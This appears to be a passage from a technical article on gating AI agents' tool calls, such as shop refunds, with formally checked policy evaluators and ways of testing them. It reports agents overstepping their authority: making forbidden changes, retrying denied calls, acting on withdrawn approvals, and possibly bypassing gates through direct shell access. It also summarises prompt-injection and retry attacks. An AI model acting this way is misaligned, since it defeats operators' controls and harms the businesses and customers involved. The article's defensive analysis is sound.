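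An 85% success rate would be far too low for authorization. To pass with a required rate of 99.9%, an agent would need more than 3,800 runs without an error. Comparing two versions of a model at error rates this low takes even more runs. By Bhardwaj's formula, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real decline needs about 214 runs of each version when the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, but about 25,600 runs of each when the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

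Sequential tests reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, for example 90% and 80%. The test starts with a ratio of 1. After each run, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result at the unacceptable rate, divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. In this example, a success multiplies the ratio by 8/9 and a failure doubles it. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one, the agent passes when the ratio falls to about 0.105 and fails when it reaches 18.

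In this example, 20 successes in a row are enough to pass and five failures in a row are enough to fail. If the true rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error probabilities. It can take longer if the true rate is between the two. With stricter rates of 99.9% and 99%, an agent needs 249 successes in a row to pass.

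In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs per check instead of 100, which cut the average cost from $0.287 to $0.064. The experiments covered four models and three kinds of task, including customer support. Every agent passed every run, so the experiments measured how quickly the method approves a good agent, not whether it catches one that has become worse. Bhardwaj planned to test that separately by deliberately introducing faults. For a security check, 22 clean runs are weak evidence, because the true error rate could still be almost 13% by the exact version of the rule of three.

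AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of an agent's behaviour, which record details such as the tools it used, the length of its replies and their cost. It detected differences in 86% of these comparisons even though the success rate hadn't changed. An operator might learn from a changed fingerprint that something about the model is different, but not whether the agent's authorization decisions have become less accurate.

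Another problem is that running many regression tests at once produces more false alarms. If a tester has 200 saved requests and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten tests will raise one even when nothing has changed. AgentAssay uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many of them, so each test needs more runs to detect a real decline.

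### Attackers choose their requests

The average error rate describes requests drawn at random from the generator, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. If a model has an average error rate of 0.01% but wrongly allows a $900 refund 5% of the time when the customer's email uses a particular phrase, an attacker who uses that phrase faces the 5% rate. Random testing may never reveal the phrase. If it occurs in one generated request in 100,000, a test of 10,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of including it.

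An attacker who can submit that request 59 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one payment approved if the answers are independent. A tester can use the same formula to calculate how many runs it takes to see an error. Retrying doesn't help against a deterministic evaluator, which denies the same request on the same facts every time. Larsen raises a similar concern about refusals, since someone who keeps asking may eventually receive an answer the model normally withholds.

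An agent with no malicious intent may call the refund tool again after a denial because it is trying to complete its task. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a false allow, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one.

An operator can limit the number of attempts, or store each denial and return it whenever the same request comes back. If the system matches requests by the full text of the prompt, adding a word is enough to get a new decision. Comparing the formal request (principal, action, resource and context) is safer, but a customer could still get a new decision by asking for $899 instead of $900.

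Voting also makes retries less effective. A majority vote of five reduces a 5% chance of error to about 0.12%, so an attacker would need roughly 2,600 attempts instead of 59. But an attacker who can try different wordings will look for one that the model gets wrong more than half the time, and voting makes an error on that request more likely.

A test against attackers therefore has to search for the highest value of *p*(*x*), not estimate its average. The rule of three has no equivalent for a maximum, because a dangerous request can be arbitrarily rare among the generator's inputs. The published reliability tests mostly don't address this problem. Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Bhardwaj tested agents against deliberate manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues, however, left safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well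 99% of the time and does serious harm in the remaining 1%.

### New models and new prompts

When a Cedar engineer changes how the Rust code handles dates, other engineers can read the change and see that it doesn't affect the comparison of amounts, so earlier tests of that comparison remain good evidence. A language model has no separate section for amounts. The same weights and prompt contribute to every decision, so a new version of either can change *p*(*x*) for any request. Strictly speaking, an upper bound calculated for the old version doesn't apply to the new one.

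The operator may not know about the change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can update a hosted model or the systems that run it, and that a customer's temperature and seed settings don't protect against this. In Bhardwaj's hypothetical example, a support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced update. An update could also happen partway through a test, and the result would then describe a mixture of two models.

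AgentAssay has an option to save money by starting a sequential test with the evidence from earlier runs, but the test's error probabilities then hold only if the old and new versions have nearly the same success rate. The tester can't assume this after an update, because the test is meant to find out whether the success rate has changed.

An operator who relies on a model's decisions should therefore use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat all the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the template changes. Repeating the 10,000 requests behind an upper bound of 0.0003 takes another 10,000 model calls each time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting from time to time even if none of these has changed, because the databases and tools around an agent change too.

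## Using the reference evaluator to make the decision

To test a language model as a judge, the harness needs a correct decision from the reference evaluator, which produces one in microseconds. If the shop can run the evaluator in a test, it can usually run it in production too, so it doesn't need to use a slower, more expensive and less reliable model to decide whether a refund is permitted.

This argument applies to nearly every request that the comparison covers. A comparison needs a formal policy, a formal request and the facts that the policy mentions. If the shop has all three for Ana's refund, a gate can decide it. Without the policy, the gate can't decide, but the tester also has no correct answer to compare with the model's. The main exception is a request that depends on a fact that a generator can invent for a test but the shop can't supply in production, such as whether Ana's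 parcel really arrived damaged.

AWS also wants the decision made outside the model. It considers hard-coded workflows and human approval of every action unsatisfactory as the main control, because hard-coding removes the flexibility that makes an agent worth using, and reviewers soon approve actions without much thought.

With a gate in place, the model only proposes actions. Differential testing then covers deterministic code like Cedar's instead of the model, so one run per input is enough. A team that uses Cedar also benefits from AWS's nightly comparisons. Replacing the model doesn't weaken the evidence from these tests, because the gate's code stays the same.

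### What a gate can't cover

Some rules are hard to write as formulas, such as a shop's instruction to its staff to be generous with loyal customers. The gate can enforce a limit of $500 and let the model decide what is generous within it, but a customer who lies convincingly about a broken lamp may still get $400. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) accept a similar weakness in their own gate, which doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

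A gate can also make an agent less useful. It denies the refund on day 93 for a parcel that the courier lost, where a language model might have made a reasonable exception.

Finally, a gate can use only the facts it receives. The text of a shell command often doesn't show what the command will do. If the agent tells Ben that his refund is on its way, there is no tool call to evaluate. These gaps limit how many of the model's mistakes a gate can prevent, but they don't make the model a more reliable judge.

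### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a gate of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced it on 3 March for thirteen regions. An operator stores policies in a policy engine and attaches the engine to an AgentCore Gateway, the server through which the agent reaches its tools. The gateway intercepts each tool call, has Cedar evaluate it, and passes it on only if the decision is allow.

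The gateway builds the request as in the earlier $450 refund example, taking the user's details from the signed login token and the tool inputs from the model. Policies can also use the current time, which comes from the system clock.

AWS's example is a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, excluding limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the token, and the quantity and product types come from the model. As AWS points out, the gate will reject any value the policy doesn't permit, but it doesn't check that a stated quantity of 50 matches the order.

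The shop could not use its refund policy unchanged. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource must be a gateway and policies can't define new entity types, so `resource.customer.fraudFlag` has nothing to refer to. The shop would have to add the fraud flag to the customer's login token or have the refund tool check the flag.

AWS calls the gateway a checkpoint that the model "can't circumvent", but this applies only to tools that the agent reaches through the gateway. Neither AWS's announcement nor its argument for Cedar reports how many attacks the product stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks, so that evidence has to come from research systems.

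### Rules that depend on history

The shop's $500 limit applies to each refund separately, so an agent could refund $500 on the same order three times. A stateless evaluator, which keeps no record of earlier requests, can't prevent this on its own. Its decision is a function *e*(*r*, *E*) of the request *r* and the entity data *E*. If nothing relevant in either changes between two calls, the evaluator can't allow the first refund and deny the second.

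One solution is to store the history as data. If each order records how much the shop has already refunded, an ordinary Cedar policy can limit the total:

```
// Policy 3: no more than $500 in total on one order
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.refundedCents + context.amountCents > 50000
};
```

This works only if the shop updates `refundedCents` before the next decision. If two $300 refunds arrive together, the gate may read a total of zero both times and allow $600.

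Other rules depend on more than a running total. The agent might have to look up an order before changing it, or get the customer's approval for a particular refund. Developers could store a separate attribute for each such fact, but they would have to anticipate every fact a later rule might require.

AWS has since extended its product to cover rules of this kind. Its *Policy authoring guide* describes Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds two kinds of condition that Cedar can't express. A `when temporal` condition depends on earlier events in the same session. A `when guardrails` condition depends on a score that a guardrail computes during evaluation, such as a score for prompt attacks.

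The seven theorems cover only plain Cedar, so they don't by themselves show that the new conditions work correctly. If a language model computes the guardrail score, the decision may become unpredictable again.

History makes differential testing harder too. The generator has to produce sequences of events instead of single requests, and the reference has to process the same sequences. When the two programs disagree, the cause may be an event many steps earlier, so the reducer should try deleting events as well as policies and attributes.

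### How LeanGuard decides

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate whose policies can refer to past events. When an agent proposes a tool call, LeanGuard evaluates the policy using the relevant facts from the application's own records. It never treats text in tool outputs as evidence, so an injected note claiming that the customer has approved a payment does not affect the decision.

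A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit authorizes a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. For the rules that apply to a call,

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurs).

A Cedar author can get the effect of a requirement by writing a `forbid` policy with an `unless` clause. A more important difference is how the two systems handle errors. If Ben's record has no `fraudFlag`, Cedar skips the fraud policy and allows the refund, while LeanGuard denies the refund because it can't evaluate a relevant rule.

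Three operators refer to past events:

| Operator | Meaning | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | A condition held at the preceding relevant event | The agent's last step on this order was to read its status |
| ONCE | A matching event happened earlier | The agent has looked up this order |
| SINCE | A condition has held continuously since some earlier event | The session has had the same customer since the identity check |

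A policy can restrict each operator to a time period, or to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource. It can therefore limit each order to one refund by requiring that the order has no earlier refund.

LeanGuard also records a reservation before the tool runs, so a second refund can't get through while the first is still in progress. If the first refund's outcome is unknown, the reservation stays. A customer's approval applies to one exact call and works only once.

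### The soundness theorem

LeanGuard runs its policies as Lean code, so it has no separate production evaluator to compare with a model. Sankar and colleagues instead define the meaning of the policy language a second time, using a Lean library for temporal logic, which deals with statements about sequences of events. They prove that for every history, the evaluator accepts exactly when this second definition does. An evaluator that denied everything would satisfy Cedar's seven properties but not this equivalence, which also requires the evaluator to accept whenever the second definition does.

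The soundness theorem is that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy. Lean checks the proofs when the policy is built, so checking them adds no delay to individual decisions.

The theorem protects an application only if the facts LeanGuard receives match the application's real state and every tool call with consequences passes through the gate. An agent that can run arbitrary shell commands might bypass the gate by contacting the payment service directly.

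One way to enforce the second condition is to make the tools themselves refuse unauthorized calls. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate from Fatmi's company that issues a signed permission for each approved action. The tool runs only if it receives a permission for that exact action. In the company's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permission succeeded.

### LeanGuard's tests

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, τ²-bench and DTap. In τ²-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. The researchers used 278 tasks from retail, airline and telecom support. A language model drafted Lean versions of the rules that a gate could enforce, and people corrected the drafts. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines. DTap tests agents against prompt injection. Direct attacks give the harmful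 instruction straight to the agent, and indirect attacks hide it in material the agent reads.

With LeanGuard, the agents in this table also received feedback after a denial, naming the broken rule and suggesting what to do:

| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
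| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. In about half of them, the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as looking up a booking before changing it. The true number is probably higher, because Sankar and colleagues counted these calls by replaying logs, which didn't show whether customers had consented. The zero in the other column is guaranteed by design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it allows. It confirms that the denied calls never reached the tools, but it doesn't confirm that the policy was right.

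When denials included feedback, the overall drop in completed τ²-bench tasks was not statistically significant. Retail completion still fell by 7.9 percentage points, while airline and telecom completion rose slightly. When denials came without feedback, overall completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

These tests also partly show what the formal rules left out. A language model read the conversations and still reported violations in 88 of those with LeanGuard and feedback. Of the 97 calls it objected to, 34 involved behaviour the Lean policy had no rule for, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. Not all of these were real violations, and some involved matters that the written policy didn't regulate either.

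### What the DTap results mean

The steep fall in legitimate tasks completed on DTap mostly results from the permissions the researchers chose. Agents could read the customer's records and public data but had no authority to write anything. Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents completed without the guard but failed with it, 810 first failed because the agent tried to write without authority or approval. Another 992 failed because LeanGuard denied patient registration in the medical tests. Only 67 first failed because LeanGuard couldn't determine what a call would do.

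The same choice makes the protection look better than it would be in ordinary use. A gate that denies every write will stop any attack that needs one. In DTap's telecom domain, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% and left success on legitimate tasks at about 75%, but those tasks rarely needed to write. DTap therefore doesn't show how well LeanGuard separates legitimate writes from harmful ones. LeanGuard did allow legitimate writes on τ²-bench, but those tests included no attacks.

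None of the 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap involved a call that changed data. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext. For one group of attacks that needed only a reply, LeanGuard lowered the success rate modestly, from 41.0% to 30.2%.

### Replaying 7,720 decisions

Sankar and colleagues later replayed the logs of the guarded τ²-bench conversations and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. An operator could replay a log in the same way to investigate a disputed refund months later, as long as the log recorded the facts and earlier events.

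The replay used the same policies and recorded facts as the original decisions, so it would also have reproduced any mistakes in those policies or facts. For the 1,613 denials, Lean checked a proof that the policy denied the call, which gives some protection against faults in the compiled code. The paper reports no such proofs for the 6,107 allows, which could do more harm if they were wrong.

The researchers also used the replay to look for corrections. A wrong value in the tool call caused 252 denials. For 88 of these, Lean found a small change, usually sending a refund to the original payment method, and proved that the corrected call was admissible under the policy. The median search took 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on real conversations is unknown.

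### Progent and FORGE

LeanGuard's policies stay fixed while the agent works. In Progent, by contrast, a language model writes a policy for each task, listing the tools and arguments that the task seems to need, and may revise it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the current policy and blocks calls that match no rule.

To limit the damage from a manipulated revision, Progent compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, a solver checks whether

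*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If so, the revision only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the revision needs approval. For example, approval would be needed if an email persuaded the model to allow payments to a stranger's account. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, about 6% of revisions needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving the agent's usefulness. In that test, the system approved every expansion automatically, so the result depended on the language model writing good policies, not on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the policies and expansions, no attacks succeeded.

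A policy based on the customer's task may not contain the shop's rules. When Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench, forbidden calls changed data in 36 conversations, compared with 28 without a guard. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most of these calls skipped an earlier step or didn't fit the current state of the account. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it measures violations of LeanGuard's own policy, but it still shows that limiting an agent to the tools it needs does not enforce business rules.

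FORGE takes a different approach to history. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Policies are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One of their rules is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One FORGE rule denies an action that sends data outside the organization if the action depends on both untrusted input and secret information. Further rules pass these two labels along the graph, so FORGE can trace them through several messages and agents. FORGE's guarantees, like LeanGuard's, hold only if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. The FORGE paper reports no proof that its Datalog engine is correct, but it says that other engines would work too, so a tester could compare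 two of them on the same generated graphs.

On AgentDojo, FORGE had to separate legitimate actions from attacks in tasks that often required writing. The agent already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request. With two different policies, FORGE gave these results:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, policy that blocks consequential actions after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
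| FORGE, policy that checks where each action and argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The more precise policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with almost the same protection, so much of the lost usefulness came from the less precise policy rather than from having a gate. Even with the more precise policy, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without FORGE.

A gate can also help an agent complete its tasks. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the share of airline tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5% and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%, averaged over three leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The airline gain came from the 22% of task-and-model pairs in which FORGE blocked at least one action. In those cases, the agent could use the explanation of the denial to correct its mistake. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds,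 measured from the agent's side, which is a small delay for an agent that takes about a minute to finish a task.

### What the agent's proposals still show

Once a gate makes the decisions, its denials show how often the agent attempts something forbidden, not how many improper refunds get through. The operator can count these attempts during ordinary use because the gate decides every proposal.

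In LeanGuard's bare-denial runs, agents kept retrying blocked actions, so 983 blocked calls represented only 620 different actions. Counting different actions, or conversations with at least one denial, is better than counting blocked calls.

A denial also doesn't mean that the agent has done something dangerous. On DTap, excluding the medical tests, LeanGuard would have stopped a call in 76.2% of legitimate conversations run without a guard, compared with 72.6% of conversations with attacks. The policy was so strict that denials could not distinguish legitimate conversations from attacks. In one of FORGE's tests, agents in a drug-safety system skipped an approval step 40 times in 15 trials, but they obtained approval after each denial, and all 15 trials produced the right answer.

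The reasons for denials can be more useful than the total. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 534 calls to tools outside the agent's own interface, nearly all of them to tools meant for the customer's phone. AWS's gateway hides tools that the policy would always deny, and AWS argues that an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. An operator who saw many calls like those on τ²-bench would know not to rely on hiding tools, and could clarify the agent's instructions.

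Changes in the attempt rate can also reveal the effects of a model update. Suppose the shop's agent attempts a forbidden refund in 5% of conversations, and a new model raises this to 7%. By the formula Bhardwaj uses for regression tests, the shop needs about 2,400 conversations with each model for a 90% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A busy shop might collect that many in a few days. If the gate works, the additional attempts cost the shop no money in the meantime.

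The shop's customers may have changed during those days too. To find out whether the model is the cause, the shop can run both versions on the same saved conversations, with copies of the tools that don't move real money. It should keep the policy fixed during the comparison, because a new rule can raise the number of denials even if the agent behaves as before.

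## Turning an agent's action into the question the evaluator answers

A gate never evaluates a refund directly. It evaluates a request that another program has built from the agent's tool call, the login and the shop's records. If that program makes a mistake, a correct evaluator can approve a harmful refund. In each of these cases the shop should refuse, but policies 1 to 3 allow the request:

| Fault | What the agent is about to do | What the evaluator receives |
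|---|---|---|
| Wrong customer | Refund Ana's order while Ben is logged in | Session customer: Ana |
| Dropped argument | Refund five lamps at $120 each | Amount: $120 |
| Old balance | Refund $300 on an order that has already had $400 refunded | Refunded so far: $0 |

In the first case, a developer took the session customer from the order instead of the login, so policy 1 compares Ana with Ana. In the second, the refund tool multiplies an amount by a quantity, but the request contains only the amount. In the third, the gate reads the balance from a copy of the shop's records made before the $400 refund.

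Comparing the production evaluator with the reference evaluator doesn't reveal these mistakes, because both programs receive the same wrong request. Let *r* be the request the gate built and *r*\* the request that would accurately describe the refund and the shop's records. Differential testing checks whether *s*(*r*) = *e*(*r*), but the shop needs *s*(*r*) = *e*(*r*\*).

The first two cases are mistranslations, in which the request misdescribes the action or who is asking for it. The third is a stale fact. A fact can also be untrue from the start, for example if the model copies the wrong order date into its tool call. Sometimes the evaluator receives no request, because the agent has run a script that contacts the payment service directly. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where somebody placed it. LeanGuard's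 soundness theorem assumes that the facts are true and that no action bypasses the gate.

Ready-made translations from tool calls to Cedar requests leave out much of what the refund policies need. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes one for the Strands agent framework, which has the same limitation as AWS's gateway. The translation uses the same resource for every call and includes the order only as a number among the tool's arguments, so a policy can't look up the order's customer or balance unless the developer supplies them another way.

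Units are also easy to get wrong. AWS generates the types in a request from the tool's description, so an input declared as an integer becomes a Cedar integer. If the shop's developers changed the refund tool from cents to whole dollars, the type would stay the same and the policy would still pass validation. Its limit of 50000 would then permit refunds of up to $50,000.

### Two faults in Cedar's integrations

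Two advisories from the summer of 2026 concern code that connects applications to Cedar. The first, CVE-2026-55772, affects CedarJava, a library that lets Java programs use the Rust evaluator. OSV classifies the fault as type confusion. The evaluator could treat an ordinary record in the request as a reference to an entity, but only if the application let a caller control the structure of some of the request's data and a policy used that data. Versions 2.3.6, 3.4.1 and 4.9.0 fix the fault.

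The second advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), concerns a component that adds Cedar to web applications built with Express, a JavaScript framework. The component and Express could interpret the same request differently, so Cedar could authorize one operation while Express ran another. Version 0.3.0 of the component fixes the fault. Both faults have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

Neither fault was in the logic that Cedar's theorems cover. AWS's nightly comparison of the Rust and Lean evaluators could not have found them either, because it starts with requests already in Cedar's form. (The nine bugs that Cedar's tests missed, by contrast, were in Cedar's own code.)

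Differential testing could still help if it started one step earlier. For the Express component, a tester could generate web requests, pass each one to both the component and the router, and check that they choose the same operation. For CedarJava, the tester could build a request in Java and compare it with what the Rust evaluator receives. An agent's gate and its tools also interpret the same call separately, so this kind of test would suit them.

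### One policy at four interception points

An operator may need to intercept an agent's actions in several places, each with its own translation code. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested whether a policy has the same effect at each of four such places in Oathpost, a system Shaw wrote. Oathpost can intercept an action in a wrapper around each tool function, in a gateway in front of a tool server, in a proxy on the agent's network connection, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four send their requests to one decision service.

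Shaw took 186 hand-written cases from Oathpost's test suite and generated 1,360 more, which had no expected answers. The generated cases varied details that programs often interpret differently, such as unusual characters and alternative spellings of network addresses. Each run made 1,865 comparisons between the wrapper's results, used as the baseline, and those from the other three interception points. The results matched in every comparison, including the decision, the result of every rule and the audit log record.

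The generated cases found one defect. Some numeric values, none of which appeared in the hand-written cases, stopped the hook from consulting the policy. Depending on the configuration, Oathpost then either refused the call without recording a decision or failed to stop it. The error was in a preliminary check inside the hook, which was based on a wrong assumption about what the decision service would accept. The policy and the decision service were both correct.

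The 1,865 matches also cover less of the policy than readers might assume. Of the 1,540 cases the decision service could evaluate, the tests could not send 1,195 through the tool gateway, 1,188 through the hook, and 367 through the proxy. Shaw attributes most of the gap for the gateway and the hook to the test setup, but some of it comes from the interception points themselves. For example, a web request has no field for a chain of people who delegated their authority.

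A rule can fail to take effect when a call lacks a field that the rule checks. For example, if a call reaches Oathpost's decision service without a destination, the service treats rules about destinations as not applicable and allows the call, even if the policy lists the only permitted destinations. Operators therefore need to check that every important rule can take effect at each interception point.

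### When a wrong request gets the right decision

Shaw next deliberately broke the interception points to see which faults the tests would catch. One fault removed the arguments from every request before it reached the decision service. This changed the outcome in 120 of 217 applicable cases. In the other 97, the tests caught the fault only because they compared the recorded request with the original call. When the proxy dropped the destination, comparing outcomes caught the fault in 46 of 131 cases, while comparing requests caught it in all 131.

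A dropped argument has no effect on the decision if no policy uses it. Suppose the gate leaves the refund tool's payment method argument out of the request. Policies 1 to 3 don't mention payment methods, so every decision is still correct. If the shop later adds a forbid policy for refunds to a card other than the original one, Cedar gets an error when it looks for the missing value, skips the policy and allows the refund. A test that compares requests would find the fault before anyone wrote that policy.

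The tests caught every fault that Shaw injected this way, in all 2,660 combinations of case and fault. But the faults came from the test suite's own list, so this result mainly shows that the suite detects what its author designed it to detect.

Changes to the source code were a harder test. Shaw made 149 versions of the interception code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted field or a reversed condition. A mutant survives if no test detects the change. The hand-written cases left 73 survivors. Two of these were missing the field that records whose authority the agent is acting on, a fault similar to the wrong-customer one in the refund example. The generated cases caught both.

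### Why two engines can share a mistake

Oathpost's decision service evaluates every request with two policy engines, one written in Python and the other in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project. If they disagree about which rules a request breaks, the service refuses to decide. This is N-version programming applied to authorization in live use. Shaw measured how well it works with 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, of which 343 loaded:

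| Result | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 | 66% |
| No test noticed the change | 86 | 25% |
| An engine reported an error | 9 | 3% |
| The policy would not compile | 8 | 2% |
| Only the changes to be made to a call's arguments differed | 7 | 2% |
| The engines agreed, but a hand-written expected answer was different | 5 | 1% |

Some of the 86 survivors behave exactly like the original program, so 25% is an upper limit on the share of real faults that the tests missed. For 17 of the 228 mutants, the engines disagreed on only one of 1,539 cases, so a smaller set of tests could easily have missed them.

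The seven mutants that affected only arguments show a gap in the live check. Oathpost can return changes for the caller to apply to a call before making it, such as removing an access key. The service compares the rule violations that the engines report, but not these changes, so it would have returned a decision for all seven.

Faults in shared code are harder to catch. Both Oathpost engines use the same helper functions to parse network addresses, file paths and the locations of arguments. If *h* is a helper and *f* and *g* are the engines, the service compares *f*(*h*(*x*)) with *g*(*h*(*x*)). When *f* and *g* are equivalent, the two results match even when *h* is wrong.

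Suppose a helper at the shop reads the order date 03/04/2026 as 3 April when it was 4 March. Two independently written evaluators would both correctly add 90 days to the wrong date and allow refunds up to 30 days too late.

In Shaw's experiment, of the 107 helper mutants that loaded, 38 (36%) survived, compared with 3 of 63 (5%) in the Python engine. Five mutants were exposed only by an expected answer, and all five were in the helpers. However, 51 helper mutants made the engines disagree, presumably because the engines don't always use the helpers' output in the same way.

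Adding the 1,360 generated cases raised the number of engine mutants caught only from 243 to 249, partly because those cases had no expected answers to expose an error shared by the evaluators. The remedies are to write some expected answers by hand or to give each evaluator its own parsing code. Cedar's Rust code and Lean model parse IP addresses separately, so the nightly comparison revealed that they treated octal numbers differently.

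All these figures come from one author's tests of their own unreleased system, with synthetic requests and a policy written for the tests. They show which faults each kind of comparison can miss, but not how often other systems have such faults.

### Authority that expires before the action

A request can be accurate when the gate evaluates it but out of date by the time the tool acts. Suppose the shop adds an exception that lets a manager approve refunds above $500. A manager approves $900 for Ana, and the agent reads the approval. The manager then withdraws it because Ana's bank has already reversed the payment. If nothing checks the approval again before the tool issues the refund, Ana gets the money twice.

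*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security faults, all since fixed, in which agent products did something that a person's approval or a standing rule didn't cover. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something different from what the approval named, displayed or recorded. Thirteen of the faults were in one product, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

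Santos-Grueiro's solution, commit-time authorization, makes the final check part of the action. The service that pays the refund checks the authority and makes the payment in one indivisible operation, so nothing can change in between. The payment needs a justification with up to five parts:

- an approval that is still in force
- the facts on which the approval relied, still unchanged
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
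- a match between the approved action and the exact action about to happen
- a workflow that nobody has cancelled or replaced.

A policy must always require the approval and the match, and declares which of the others apply. All the parts must belong to the same justification. In symbols, the service requires

∃*J* ∀*k*: part *k* of justification *J* is valid,

and not the weaker condition

∀*k* ∃*J*: part *k* of justification *J* is valid.

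For example, suppose one manager approves a $900 refund based on version 7 of Ana's order record. The record then changes to version 8 because Ana has returned only half the goods. A second manager approves the refund based on version 8, then withdraws the approval. A service that checks each condition separately finds that the first manager's approval is still in force and that the second manager's was based on the current record, so it pays the refund even though neither approval meets both conditions. Requiring a single approval to meet both conditions prevents this mistake.

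If approvals and orders are in one database, it can lock the relevant records so that they don't change between the check and the payment. Such a lock doesn't work across separate services, so the approval service issues a reservation, a permission that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The order service uses up the reservation in the same operation as the payment. If a reservation lasts *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the payment can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued the reservation. If the manager withdraws the approval during that time, the payment can still go through, so a shorter reservation is safer but more likely to expire unused.

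### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

A more attentive agent might seem to make this machinery unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which they had to read records, prepare a change and make it. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. Without a protected service, the agents completed this many tasks through an unauthorized change:

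| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures for Fable leave out runs in which its provider refused a request. In the no-signal column, the agents could have discovered the change with their ordinary tools in only 14 of the 36 cases. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet in only 12.

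Even a careful agent can't react to anything that happens after its last step. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, pauses for a person's approval and then runs the approved call without giving the model another turn. In 23 test runs where the facts changed during this pause, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized changes. Santos-Grueiro's check blocked all 28 when it was added in matching runs.

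In another case, the agents asked for two changes to the same record at once. Both changes received approval for the record's current version, and making the first put the second's approval out of date. Unmodified LangChain made both changes anyway.

Checking again just before acting is not enough. In tests with separate approval and record services, a second check by the client stopped the change if the approval had already been withdrawn. When the approval was withdrawn just after that check, the unauthorized change went through in all 15 runs. It went through in none of the runs with reservations, but in those runs the approval was always withdrawn before the approval service issued a reservation, so they didn't test the period of risk that remained after it was issued.

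The added safety can slow a busy system. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, at most one succeeded, because its change made the others' reservations out of date. That is the right result for competing refunds, but the other 15 have to obtain new permission.

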